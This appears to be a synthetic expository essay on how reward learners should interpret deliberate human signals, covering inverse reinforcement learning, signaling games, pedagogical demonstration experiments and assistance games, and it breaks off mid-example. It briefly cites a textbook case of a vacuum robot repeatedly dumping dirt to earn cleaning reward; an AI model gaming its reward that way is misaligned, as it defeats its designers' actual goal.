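# Deliberate signals in human behavior and how a reward learner should read them

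## Learning goals from behavior, and what a signaling game is

A reward learner is a system that infers what a person wants from what the person does, and acts on that inference. Music recommenders work this way, and so do robots that learn a chore by watching someone do it. People often know that a system is learning from them, and some change what they do because of it. Much of the theory behind these systems, however, treats behavior as evidence that people leave without meaning to inform anyone, like a footprint.

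In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) asked people who had just tried a music player whether they ever "talk" to their algorithm or hide things from it. One participant said that "sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm." They had hated a Blink-182 song they heard during the session but pressed thumbs-up anyway, because they love the band and punk music in general and wanted to hear similar groups.

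If the machine interprets that thumbs-up as enjoyment of the song, it will be wrong about the song and roughly right about the genre. Discarding the press as noise would lose information the listener deliberately provided. To get both the song and the genre right, the machine would need to infer that the listener pressed the button as a signal to it, and what the listener expected it to do next.

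The press was a signal, meaning behavior that someone chooses at least partly for what an observer will infer from it. Skipping a song out of boredom is a cue, meaning behavior that carries information, here about taste, but wasn't chosen for that purpose. The demonstrator is the person whose behavior the learner observes, and the goal, written θ, is what the demonstrator wants.

### Inferring a reward from behavior

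In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation or action, and an algorithm searches for the behavior that collects the most reward. A good reward function is hard to write. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt does best by repeatedly dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again.

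Inverse reinforcement learning runs the problem backwards. Given measurements of an actor's behavior over time, the task is to determine the reward function that the actor is optimizing. This is a different aim from copying. In imitation learning, as Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, draw the line, the learner tries to recover the behavior itself, while in the inverse problem it looks for a reward whose maximization would reproduce the behavior. The detour pays off in a kitchen the robot has never seen, where copied arm movements are useless but "coffee made, nothing broken" still applies. (The robot should not come to want coffee itself, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out. Its objective is the person's reward, and watching the person is how it finds out what that is.)

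Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) starts by characterizing all the reward functions under which a given behavior would be optimal. There are generally many, and they always include the useless function that gives every outcome the same reward, since any behavior is optimal under it. People also make mistakes, so a learner that assumes perfectly optimal behavior would have to rule out the true goal after the demonstrator's first mistake.

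The usual repair is to assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better actions more often without always choosing the best one. Many papers call this the Boltzmann model. For an action a and a goal θ,

P(a | θ) = exp(β · Q(a, θ)) / Σ exp(β · Q(a′, θ)),

where Q(a, θ) is the value of the action to someone with that goal, including its long-run consequences, and the sum runs over every action a′ that the person could have taken. The number β sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely and behavior carries no information. As β grows, the probability piles up on the best action, and in the limit the model turns back into the demand for perfect optimality.

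Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the Boltzmann model from an assumption about how far a person's choices fall short of the best available reward. If the average shortfall is ε and nothing else is assumed about the person, the Boltzmann model is the probability distribution that fits with the most entropy (the least committed one). A larger ε gives a smaller β. This is a decent argument for using the formula as a default, though it doesn't show that actual human errors look like this. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still introduces it as the "standard" model of how an expert picks actions.

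With a likelihood in hand, the learner can apply Bayes' rule:

P(θ | a) ∝ P(a | θ) · P(θ).

The learner starts from a prior P(θ) over goals, multiplies it by how likely each goal made the observed action, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. For a series of actions, it multiplies the likelihoods together, assuming that the choices are independent once the goal is fixed. The result is a probability distribution over possible goals. When the learner has to act on a single estimate, the average of that distribution is a good choice. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) credits Ramachandran and Amir with showing in 2007 that optimizing for the average minimizes the expected loss.

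Some made-up numbers for the thumbs-up example illustrate the update. Suppose the recommender considers only two goals, "enjoys this song" and "doesn't enjoy it", and starts at even odds. It assumes that pressing thumbs-up is worth 1 to a listener who enjoys the song and 0 to one who doesn't, with the values reversed for leaving the button alone. After one press, its belief that the listener enjoys the song is exp(β) / (exp(β) + 1), which is 73 percent at β = 1, 88 percent at β = 2 and more than 99 percent at β = 5. For the listener who hated the song, all of these updates are in the wrong direction, and the error is larger the more rational the recommender assumes people are.

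### Comparisons, ratings and clicks

The same logic applies to many kinds of feedback besides demonstrations. Jeon and colleagues treat each kind as a choice from a set of options, with a rule that maps each option to something the robot might do. When a person compares two robot trajectories, the options are those two trajectories. When a person switches the robot off, the alternative was to leave it running, so the learner can infer that the person preferred a stopped robot to what it was about to do. The learner can read a reward or punishment as a comparison between what the robot did and what the person expected of it. A click is also a choice, and its options are the items on the screen.

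Reward models for language models come from comparisons. People see two answers to one prompt and pick the better, and developers fit a model that gives each answer a score r so that the probability of preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is

P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))).

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. It is the noisily rational formula with two options and β absorbed into the scale of the scores. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the probabilities. Developers usually take an existing language model, attach a small layer that outputs a single number, and adjust the whole model until the answers people chose tend to outscore the ones they rejected. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes this setup in detail. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well.

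Whether this counts as inverse reinforcement learning is partly a matter of taste. Sun and van der Schaar say it does, because the method infers an underlying objective from human feedback. Lambert agrees that the high-level problem is the same, but says the implementation and focus differ so much that people often treat the two as separate areas of study. The distinction hardly matters for reading deliberate behavior, because both use the same kind of likelihood.

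### What the likelihood leaves out

That likelihood contains the person's goal, the available actions and a noise level, but no term for the learner. Under this model, a demonstrator with goal θ behaves the same way regardless of whether a robot is watching, how capable the robot is, or what it will do with what it sees.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that classical inverse reinforcement learning assumes the human acts optimally in isolation, "as if no robot exists". Cen and colleagues describe a similar assumption in recommender systems, where designers commonly assume that a user will "like" a given video with the same probability whichever algorithm served it. In their model, a naive user who sees an item Z picks the response B that maximizes the immediate payoff U(Z, B). A strategic user maximizes the sum of payoffs over all T rounds with the platform, given some belief about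 how the platform turns responses into recommendations. The two behave identically if T = 1, since there is no later round to influence, but they can respond differently when there are more rounds. For example, someone who would enjoy a cat video may scroll past it because they expect that watching it would fill their feed with nothing but cats. A system that assumes naive users will record this as a lack of interest in cats.

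From here on, a literal demonstrator is a person who pursues the goal and ignores the observer, and a literal learner is one that assumes it is watching such a person. A teaching demonstrator chooses behavior partly to inform the learner, for instance by taking a roundabout path because it makes the goal easier to recognize.

The model's β parameter allows for people who do odd things, but it can't account for deliberate signals. Lowering β makes the recommender less sure that the Blink-182 listener enjoyed the song, because it gives more weight to the possibility that the press was a slip. But the listener pressed deliberately, for an informative reason, and no value of β would let the recommender infer that the listener wants more punk. Jeon and colleagues remark that some information about what people want is "purposefully communicated" and some is "leaked", for example by a row of shoes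 that somebody has lined up at the entrance. Their basic formula treats both kinds as approximately reward-maximizing choices, and so does a literal learner.

How a learner interprets behavior matters more with implicit data, because there is so much of it and people may not have meant it as feedback at all. Lambert lists time spent on a page, closing a tab and repeating a question to a chatbot among the proxies that developers may use. Lambert worries that developers use these measurements without asking how they will interact with the setting they came from once the trained model is used there.

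### Signaling games

Economists and biologists use signaling games to model behavior that someone chooses with an observer in mind. A signaling game has two players, a sender and a receiver. The sender knows its own type, but the receiver knows only how common each type is. The sender picks a signal, the receiver sees it and picks a response, and then both receive payoffs that may depend on the type, the signal and the response. In an example from *Machine Learning for Strategic Inference* (2021), a shipping company knows whether its risk of a loss is high or low this period and proposes terms for an insurance policy. The insurer sees the terms, has to guess the risk, and accepts or refuses.

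To predict what happens, theorists look for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. It consists of a strategy for the sender, σ(m | θ), which is the probability that type θ sends signal m; a strategy for the receiver, which gives the response to each signal; and a belief for the receiver, μ(θ | m), about the type behind each signal. These have to satisfy three conditions:

1. Each type sends only signals that are best for it, given how the receiver responds.
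2. After each signal, the receiver responds in a way that is best given its belief.
3. The belief follows Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies: μ(θ | m) = P(θ) · σ(m | θ) / Σ P(θ′) · σ(m | θ′), where the sum runs over all types θ′.

The first two conditions make the strategies mutual best responses. The third doesn't determine the receiver's off-path belief, meaning its belief after a signal that no type ever sends, because the denominator in Bayes' rule is then zero. That belief has to be specified separately. The definition also leaves open how people would reach an equilibrium, and which one they would reach when a game has several.

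Equilibria differ in how much the signal reveals. Suppose a streaming service wants to offer early concert tickets to a band's devoted fans. It can't see devotion, but it can see who has had the band's album on repeat all week. Casual listeners want a ticket just as much as devoted fans do. The service gains as much when a devoted fan gets a ticket as it loses when a casual listener gets one, so it offers a ticket whenever a listener is more likely to be devoted than casual.

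Suppose playing the album for a week doesn't bother devoted fans at all but bores casual listeners so much that no ticket would make up for it. Devoted fans play the album, casual listeners don't, and the service offers tickets to the people who played it. No one would gain by changing their behavior. This is a separating equilibrium, in which people of different types behave differently, so their behavior reveals their type.

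If the boredom is mild and most listeners are devoted, casual listeners play the album too. Since everyone plays it, the service learns nothing from it, stays at its prior, and offers a ticket to everyone who played. This is a pooling equilibrium, in which different types behave alike. It depends on an off-path belief, which is what the service would believe about a listener who did something no one does in equilibrium, in this case not playing the album. Everyone has reason to keep playing if the service would assume that such a listener is casual and refuse the ticket. The casual listeners would stop if it would assume instead that the listener is devoted.

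Partial pooling lies between the two, with behavior giving some information about the type but not always settling it. Suppose the boredom is half as bad as a ticket is good, and only 100 of 300 listeners are devoted. All 100 of them play the album, and so do 100 of the 200 casual listeners. Half of the people who play it are then devoted, so the service is indifferent between offering them a ticket and not, and it offers tickets to half of them at random. For a casual listener, an even chance of a ticket exactly offsets the boredom, so some play the album and others don't. The service can be certain that anyone who didn't play the album is casual, but its belief that someone who did is devoted rises only from one third to one half.

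### Matching the two models

Reward learning has nearly the same parts as a signaling game, under other names.

| Reward learning | Signaling game |
|---|---|
| Demonstrator | Sender |
| Goal, θ | Type |
| Demonstration, comparison, rating or click | Signal |
| Learner | Receiver |
| What the learner does with its inference | Response |
| Prior over goals | Prior over types |
| Assumed likelihood, P(a \| θ) | Sender's strategy, σ(m \| θ) |

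The two kinds of observer differ in the last row. Both apply Bayes' rule, so both need to know how likely the behavior they saw is under each goal or type. A literal learner gets that probability from a formula its designers fixed beforehand. In a signaling game, the probability is part of the equilibrium and depends on how the receiver will respond. For the Blink-182 listener, the type is something like "wants punk, dislikes this song", the signal is the thumbs-up, and the response is whatever plays next. If the listener had expected the player to repeat that song, they would presumably not have pressed the button, even though their taste in music was the same.

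The table omits payoffs because the correspondence doesn't determine them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the human and the robot the same payoff, the human's reward, so theirs is a common-payoff game and neither side gains by deceiving the other. A streaming service that earns money from every extra hour of listening has a different payoff from its listener, and a listener who knows that may have reasons to send it different signals.

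## How showing a goal differs from pursuing it

A parent in a hurry ties a child's shoes in a few seconds. When teaching the child to tie the knot, the same parent makes slower, larger movements and may repeat the important ones. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to distinguish instrumental planning, which aims at a state of the world, such as tied shoes, from belief-directed planning, which aims at what an observer believes, such as the child's idea of how the knot works. The teaching parent does both at once, because the child still needs tied shoes.

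### Telling a signal from a cue

A behavior carries information about a goal when people with different goals behave that way with different probabilities, that is, when P(a | θ) isn't the same for every θ. Cues always carry information, and signals usually do but don't have to. In the pooling equilibrium of the concert-ticket example, casual listeners played the album only to influence what the service would infer, and the service learned nothing from it.

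So the distinction has to depend on why the person chose the action. One way to make this precise is to hold the task fixed and vary what the observer would conclude from each available action. The behavior is a signal if some such change would have led the person to act differently, and otherwise it is at most a cue.

The philosopher Paul Grice set a narrower condition in "Meaning" (1957). Spots mean measles whatever anyone intends, but a person means something by an act, in Grice's sense, only if they intend it to affect an audience through the audience's recognizing that intention. Someone who plants another man's handkerchief at a murder scene wants the detective to draw a conclusion, but the trick works only if the detective doesn't recognize that intention, so the handkerchief means nothing in Grice's sense. It is still a signal by the test above, and a learner that treats it as an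 innocent trace will be fooled. The thumbs-up for the hated Blink-182 song may also fail Grice's condition, since the listener wanted more punk and needn't have cared whether the player recognized why they pressed it.

Biologists use evolutionary history to distinguish signals from cues, since they can't ask animals what they intend. A signal is roughly a trait or act that evolved because it changes the behavior of others. Mosquitoes can find mammals by following exhaled carbon dioxide, but mammals didn't evolve to exhale it in order to attract mosquitoes, so it is a cue. In reward learning, a person's choice takes the place of natural selection, so an act is a signal if the person chose it because it would change the behavior of others.

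The two tests can disagree about habits. A cook who washes their hands after touching raw chicken shows any observer that raw chicken shouldn't touch other food. If the cook does the same thing every evening in an empty kitchen, the washing is a cue. But suppose the cook began holding up their clean hands years ago to teach their children, and still does it when alone. The gesture is a signal if judged by its origin, but a cue if judged by what would change it now. The second answer is more useful to a learner, which can then predict that the cook will keep making the gesture regardless of who is in the room.

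Someone may swing their arm wide around a mug to show a robot which mug they want, or because they have a stiff shoulder, so exaggeration alone doesn't show that a movement is a signal. The movement was a signal if the person would have made it smaller had the robot already known which mug they wanted.

An expert who knows she is being watched may work exactly as she would alone, and a recording of her hands would not show whether her work is a cue or a signal. If she doesn't care what the observer learns, it is a cue. But she may have considered a special demonstration and decided that her ordinary way of working was already the clearest one. Her work is then a signal, because she would have done something else if the ordinary way had been ambiguous.

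### A walk past the lawn

The same behavior can call for different conclusions depending on whether it is a cue or a signal. For example, a delivery robot might need to know whether a homeowner permits walking on the lawn, and start with a probability of 1/2 that they do. The homeowner walks to the gate, and the routes across the grass and along the pavement are equally long. A literal demonstrator takes each route equally often if they permit walking on the grass, and always takes the pavement if they don't.

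The robot sees the homeowner take the pavement. If it is a literal learner, Bayes' rule gives

P(permitted | pavement) = (1/2 · 1/2) / (1/2 · 1/2 + 1 · 1/2) = 1/3.

Now suppose the homeowner knows that the robot is learning and wants it to get the answer right. If walking on the grass is permitted, one walk across it takes a literal learner's belief in "permitted" from 1/2 to 1, whereas a walk along the pavement lowers it to 1/3. A teaching demonstrator who permits it therefore always takes the grass. A pragmatic learner expects this, so it sets P(pavement | permitted) to 0 and gets

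P(permitted | pavement) = (0 · 1/2) / (0 · 1/2 + 1 · 1/2) = 0.

The homeowner who wants people to keep off took the pavement in both versions. As with the expert, the observer did not change what they did. Their walk became stronger evidence only because a homeowner with the other goal would have walked somewhere else.

### Adding the observer's belief to the plan

Showing that the grass is permitted cost this homeowner nothing. Often the informative action is slower or riskier than the efficient one, and a demonstrator has to decide how much the observer's understanding is worth. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, model the decision by adding one term to the demonstrator's reward for each step:

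R_show = R(s, a, s′) + κ · (b′(θ) − b(θ)).

The first part is the ordinary task reward for taking action a in situation s and ending up in situation s′. In the second part, b(θ) and b′(θ) are the probabilities the observer assigns to the true goal before and after the step. κ measures how much the demonstrator cares about the difference between them. When κ = 0, the demonstrator is literal again.

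To use the formula, the demonstrator has to predict how the observer's belief will change. The model assumes that the demonstrator imagines a literal learner that updates its belief after each step. The demonstrator then plans over pairs of a physical situation and a belief, so the right next move from a given tile can depend on whether the observer is still confused or has understood.

If the demonstrator doesn't discount later rewards, each step contributes κ times the difference between two successive beliefs. The intermediate beliefs cancel, so the total is κ times the difference between the final and initial beliefs. The demonstrator will therefore sacrifice at most κ · (1 − bₑ) in task reward compared with the efficient route, where bₑ is the observer's final belief in the true goal after watching the efficient route. With discounting, the demonstrator also benefits from informing the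 observer early.

When a homeowner allows walking on the grass, crossing it raises by 1/2 the robot's belief that this is allowed, and taking the pavement lowers that belief by 1/6, a difference of 2/3. Suppose the homeowner is wearing new shoes, which the robot doesn't know, and getting them wet would be as bad as losing one unit of reward. The homeowner will cross the grass only if κ · 2/3 > 1, which means κ must exceed 1.5. If κ is slightly lower, they take the pavement, and the pragmatic learner becomes wrongly certain that walking on the grass is not allowed. To draw such a strong conclusion safely, a learner has to know both that the demonstrator is teaching and that teaching matters more to them than what they would lose by doing it.

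The earlier model in *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) had no task reward in this term. Its demonstrator picks a whole path with a probability proportional to the observer's resulting belief in the true goal, raised to a power α. At α = 1, a homeowner who permits walking on the grass would cross it three times out of four, because the grass and pavement routes produce beliefs of 1 and 1/3 in "permitted". A learner using this model would assign a probability of 1/5 to "permitted" after seeing the homeowner take the pavement, which is between the literal answer of 1/3 and the pragmatic answer of 0. The probability approaches 0 as α grows, so the pragmatic answer is exact only for a demonstrator who always picks the most informative path.

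The layers could continue, with a demonstrator who plans for a pragmatic learner, a learner who expects that, and so on. *Communication in Action* mostly stops after the first pragmatic learner, on the grounds that a few layers give such hierarchies most of their predictive power. The same formula also covers a demonstrator who plans over an observer's beliefs to hide a goal rather than reveal it.

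### Doing a task and showing it

Ho and colleagues tested the 2016 model by comparing people doing a task with people demonstrating it. In their first experiment, 60 people moved around a small grid with three possible goal locations. The researchers told one group where the reward was and paid them for reaching it. They told the other group to show a partner where it was, and paid them based on how well the partner then did.

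Reaching the goal reveals its location, so in principle people who were showing it didn't need to do anything special, but their routes still differed from those of people who were just doing the task. One goal could be reached by going right and then up, or up and then right, but going right first initially looked like heading for another goal in the lower right corner. For each of two goals, the researchers counted how many of three trials ended with an approach that set the goal apart from the alternatives. The average was 1.82 for people who were showing and 1.05 for people who were doing. People who were showing also swerved more on the way to the lower right corner, which the model hadn't predicted. Ho and colleagues guessed afterward that people may have swerved to make their final approach look more direct.

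The second experiment used a grid with white tiles, which were always safe, a yellow goal tile, and orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each of these last three colors either was safe or carried a penalty of two points per step, which made 8 possible reward functions. Another 60 people took part, and the researchers dropped two because of missing data, leaving 29 in each group. The researchers had everyone practice on all 8 reward functions and then told them which colors were safe. The "do" group just played for points. The "show" group also played for points, but knew that another person would watch, apply what they had learned to a different grid, and earn extra points for both of them.

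Showing a goal differs from pursuing it only when the observer has to generalize, as the partner does here by playing on a different grid. If the partner were going to play on the same grid, the best lesson would be to take the efficient route and let the partner copy it.

People in the "do" group took efficient routes. People in the "show" group wandered across several safe colors, stayed on colored tiles when white ones were available, and looped back and forth where two safe colors met.

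| Average | Do | Show |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of colors visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits to colored tiles, after the first one | 82% | 87% |
| Returns to a tile already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

The seemingly silly loops make sense if the observer is a literal learner, one that counts every step as fresh evidence. Suppose a step onto orange is twice as likely when orange is safe as when it's dangerous. A learner starting at even odds becomes 67 percent confident that orange is safe after one such step, 80 percent after two and 94 percent after four. Turning around to step on orange again is strange under every reward function, so it does little to weaken the learner's conclusion.

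Model comparisons suggest that people who were showing didn't simply move more randomly. When Ho and colleagues fitted the κ model to these data in 2018, it did better than a purely instrumental model for seven of the eight reward functions in the "show" group and for one of the eight in the "do" group. *Communication in Action* later fitted the models person by person and found the same split. The estimated weight on the observer's belief averaged 5.31 in the "show" group and 2.55 in the "do" group. The "do" estimate doesn't prove that people teach when nobody is watching, since a purely instrumental model accounted for that group about as well. The fitting procedure also didn't allow negative weights, so noise could only push the estimate up from zero.

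This experiment doesn't measure how much people will give up to inform someone, because neither extra steps nor safe tiles reduced their points. The two groups won about the same number of points.

### Taking a risk to make a point

Ho and colleagues ran a further experiment in which behaving informatively meant losing points. Players now lost one point per step and 10 per red tile, and earned 50 for reaching the goal. Green "jumper" tiles could carry the player two tiles forward instead of one. They did this three times out of four on rounds when they were strong, and one time out of four on rounds when they were weak. Of 80 participants, 39 only played. The other 41 also had a partner who would watch and then say whether the jumpers were strong or weak, and these participants won or lost 50 points depending on the partner's answer.

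A demonstrator can show that jumpers are strong by using them several times and letting the partner tally the results. A riskier way is to try to jump over a red tile. With strong jumpers, the player lands on the tile a quarter of the time, for an expected loss of 2.5 points, compared with 7.5 for weak ones. Few people would take that risk with weak jumpers, so a partner who thinks about intentions can learn something from the attempt even if it fails, while one who only tallies outcomes learns nothing extra from the choice of a red tile. Ho and colleagues simulated demonstrators planning for each kind of partner. Both jumped more than an instrumental player would, but only the one planning for a partner who reads intentions took risky jumps more often.

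People who were showing a goal made 0.71 more jumps per round than people who were only playing, and the odds that any given jump was risky were about 2.7 times as high. This is the best evidence in the series that people plan around what an observer will infer about their intentions, and it's hard to explain as general showing off. It is weaker evidence that people will make real sacrifices to teach. A right answer was worth 100 points more than a wrong one, so a risky jump that gives up 2.5 points breaks even if it makes the right answer just 2.5 percentage points more likely.

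The groups were also less clearly separated this time. The belief-directed model fitted even the "do" group better than the instrumental model did, though the average weight on the observer's belief was 1.49 in that group, compared with 5.68 for people who were showing. Perhaps some people in the "do" group acted slightly for an imagined audience, or perhaps the extra parameters captured something else about how people handle risk.

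### What observers get out of it

This effort helps only if the observer learns more. In the 2018 study by Ho and colleagues, new participants each watched one of the 464 demonstrations from the colored-tile grid and judged which of the three colors were safe. Half read that the demonstrator knew about them and was trying to show which colors were safe and which were dangerous, while the other half read nothing like this. Both groups saw demonstrations by people showing the goal and by people only pursuing it, so the study can separate how much a teacher's effort helps from how much it helps to know about that effort.

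Demonstrations by people who were showing a goal multiplied observers' odds of judging correctly by 1.5. Telling observers that the demonstrator was showing multiplied the odds by 1.14. An observer who would otherwise be right 75 percent of the time would be right about 82 and 77 percent of the time, respectively. Both also raised observers' confidence by between three and four points on a 100-point scale.

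So most of the benefit came from the demonstrator, and an observer could gain it without knowing that anyone was teaching. Ho and colleagues had already given the demonstrations to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes the demonstrator is only doing the task, and it recovered the true rewards better from showing than from doing. That is encouraging for existing systems, but the researchers had restricted the algorithm so that only the goal tile could have a positive value. Without that restriction, it might have inferred from the demonstrators' looping that the orange tiles were rewarding too.

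The benefit of the pragmatic reading is less secure. With the jumper tiles, Ho and colleagues had 320 people watch the recordings. Showing more than doubled the odds of a correct answer, but telling observers about it made no difference. Ho and colleagues point out that there were only two possible answers this time instead of eight reward functions, which may have left little for a cleverer interpretation to add. (Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, later reanalyzed human demonstrations to ask which reading is safer for a robot, and came down on the literal side.)

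Studies of children suggest that the pragmatic reading can matter a lot when the behavior is puzzling and the demonstrator announces the lesson. Ho and colleagues apply their model to a 2012 experiment by Butler and Markman, in which paperclips stuck to a wooden block while an adult was tidying a table. In one version, the adult dropped the block on the paperclips and said "Oops!" In another, the adult placed it on them deliberately without addressing the child. In a third, the adult said "Look, watch this" before deliberately placing it. The children then got blocks that weren't magnetic. Four-year-olds tried hardest to pick up paperclips with them after "Look, watch this", and their efforts didn't differ detectably between the accident and the silent deliberate act. Three-year-olds didn't show this pattern.

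A literal learner treats putting a block on paperclips as noise, since it doesn't help with the tidying. A pragmatic learner infers that the adult wanted the child to see the paperclips stick. It can also infer that an adult who goes out of their way to present evidence of magnetism probably believes that such blocks are magnetic. Ho and colleagues call this second inference amplification.

Deliberately showing an action doesn't always lead to more copying. In a 2013 experiment by Király, Csibra and Gergely, infants watched an adult switch on a light with their head. When the adult had first got the infant's attention, infants copied the head movement more often if the adult's hands had been free than if the adult had been clutching a blanket. Without that attention-getting, there was no detectable difference. Using the head while teaching is informative when the adult could have used their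 hands instead. If the adult's hands were full, the infant should learn only that the light is worth switching on.

### When people don't bother

People don't always signal when they have a student, although the experiments so far might suggest that they do. *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) gave teachers an almost ideal opportunity to signal. A learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect colored shapes worth between −10 and 10 points, and the teacher could see the values. After each round, some teachers replayed the same level while the learner watched. Their own score in the replay didn't count, so they could have picked up a single object to make a point about it, or deliberately collected bad ones. Most just played as well as they could, and Sumers and colleagues found no clear teaching strategy in the rounds where teachers didn't.

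*Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023), a larger follow-up, found the same habit. In its second experiment, 75 percent of the demonstrations (1,078 of 1,430) got the highest possible score.

This doesn't contradict the colored-tile results as much as it seems to. On the tile grid, an efficient player could walk past a safe color without ever touching it, so efficient play taught a learner little about which colors were safe. In the collecting game, playing well meant picking up good objects and leaving bad ones, which already showed a learner which were which. These teachers may have had nothing to add, like the expert, or a better lesson may have been too hard to work out in the time they had. We can't tell which from the scores, and a learner watching these teachers would have had the same difficulty.

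When the rule was moderately complex, teachers who taught by demonstration rated the game easy, but their learners rated it hard. In the first 2023 experiment, which 208 pairs completed, other teachers sent chat messages instead of demonstrating. The rule assigned a value of +1 or −1 to each combination of color, shape and fill, and learners finished by stating the value of all eight combinations. Language worked better than demonstration overall, and its advantage was larger for complex rules. Learners who had only demonstrations tended to infer a rule simpler than the true one, such as that triangles are good.

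Language lost this advantage when the teacher and the learner didn't see the same things. In the second experiment, with 284 pairs, Sumers and colleagues hid the colors and shapes from some teachers, who saw only which objects were good. These teachers couldn't write "pink triangles", so they used phrases like "top left" instead. Their learners did much worse, while demonstration worked about as well as before. In the 2020 game, learners whose teachers wrote messages without seeing colors and shapes averaged 59 points, the same as people with no teacher. Learners whose teachers demonstrated without seeing them averaged 105.

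Demonstration is also useful for instructing robots because robots and people see things differently. A person can show a robot the right mug by picking it up, without knowing how the robot's camera represents mugs.

### Praise that isn't a reward

Instead of acting, a teacher can reward or punish the learner's actions. *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) contrasts two readings of this feedback. Praise may be something the learner wants and will try to collect, as reinforcement learning suggests, or people may use praise and punishment to tell the learner which action was right.

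The two readings lead to different behavior when a learner can repeat its actions. Say you are teaching a robot dog to walk along a path to a door, and you give it +1 for a step toward the door but only −0.5 for a step back. These scores are clear as comments on each step, but a dog that maximizes total praise will walk back and forth forever, earning half a point on each round trip. A teacher who expects the dog to maximize praise therefore has to make the penalties at least as large as the rewards, while one who is commenting on steps doesn't have to think about totals.

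*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), a forerunner of the 2019 paper, used a virtual animal-training task to test whether people give feedback as comments on actions or as rewards for the learner to maximize. People gave feedback on isolated actions in one experiment and to an animal that learned as they went in another. The results of both experiments favored the first account, and the 2019 paper reaches the same conclusion.

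If that is right, many systems that learn from human approval start from the wrong likelihood. They treat the number a person gives as the value of an outcome, but the person may have chosen it to correct a particular mistake. The size of a penalty can then depend on what the teacher thinks the learner already knows. Punishment between people seems to work similarly. In experiments by Mott and Solomon (2025), some people mistook a punishment directed at them as a person for one directed at what they had done, or the reverse. Predictions of their later behavior depended on which kind they believed they had received, not the kind they had actually received.

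### When the learner is a machine

In the experiments on showing, participants had a human observer or believed they would have one. People have a lifetime of practice in guessing what another person will infer from their behavior. The κ model assumes this skill, because its demonstrator correctly predicts the observer's next belief. When the observer is a machine, a person's prediction may be badly wrong.

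People adapt their behavior to machines. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 studies of people teaching robots and sorts them by how closely the robot's learning followed the teaching. In three of the studies, scripted behavior such as gaze movement made the robot look responsive. Teachers exaggerated their actions and adjusted their timing for these robots. These were signals, even though the robots learned nothing from them. The 20 studies all come from the reference list of one earlier paper, so they show that people do this but not how often.

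The same review describes what goes wrong when teachers can't see what the robot has learned, as in the many systems that collect all the demonstrations before training. Teachers tend to give safe, repetitive demonstrations, so the robot gets few examples from the situations where it will struggle. In one study by Hou and colleagues, a robot that wasn't learning yet changed its position between trials, which made it look as if it were progressing. This gave participants a better idea of which demonstrations would be useful. They cared more about varying them, and the robot ended up performing better.

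In the κ model, a teacher like this has a good κ but a poor estimate of b′(θ). Caring more wouldn't help, because they would work harder at changing a belief that the machine doesn't have. Users who try to steer a recommender are often in the same position. Better information does seem to help. In *Training People to Reward Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) coached novices who had eight demonstrations in which to teach a robot a motor skill. The coaching used machine teaching, which starts from the learning algorithm and works out which lessons would serve it best. It improved the robot's learning by 89 percent on that skill and by 70 percent on skills the novices hadn't practiced. Gains that large suggest that untrained people's intuitions about what a robot needs differ greatly from what its algorithm can use.

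How much the mismatch matters also depends on how the algorithm uses a detour. The standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm that Ho and colleagues used differed from the learner assumed in their model of the demonstrator: it searched over a continuous range of tile values, while the model considered only eight reward functions. It still learned more from showing, because walking over several safe colors is good evidence about rewards even for a learner that doesn't treat the walk as a deliberate signal. An imitation learner would do worse, because it copies behavior and would learn to walk in loops.

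## Games in which the person teaches and the learner expects it

In the κ model, demonstrators care what an observer believes because the modelers put that concern into the reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead derive it from cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. This gives the person a reason to teach, since a robot that has the goal wrong will waste its turns, and the robot a reason to learn, since it can't pursue the reward well without knowing what earns it.

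### One reward, known to one player

At the start, a goal θ is drawn at random from a prior that both players know, but only the person sees the result. At each step, the person and the robot see the state s, choose actions a_H and a_R, and see what the other did. Both receive the reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), and the world moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R). Both players' policies can depend on the states and actions so far, but only the person's can also depend on θ. The best pair of policies has the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted.

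The best pair is always an equilibrium. If one player could gain by switching to another policy, the other would gain equally, so the original pair wouldn't have been the best. (A game can have several equilibria, and the players then need to end up in the same one.)

When two partners each have private information, there is provably no fast general method for finding the best pair of strategies. Assistance games are easier because only θ is private and it never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a reduction with an imaginary coordinator, who sees the state and all the actions but not θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the person a rule, such as "chop tomatoes if you want soup, otherwise chop spinach". This turns the game into a planning problem for a single agent that can't see part of the state, called a partially observable Markov decision process.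 The robot therefore needs to track only the current state and its belief about θ, not the history behind them.

### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work through a game with two moves. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot starts with a uniform prior over θ between 0 and 1.

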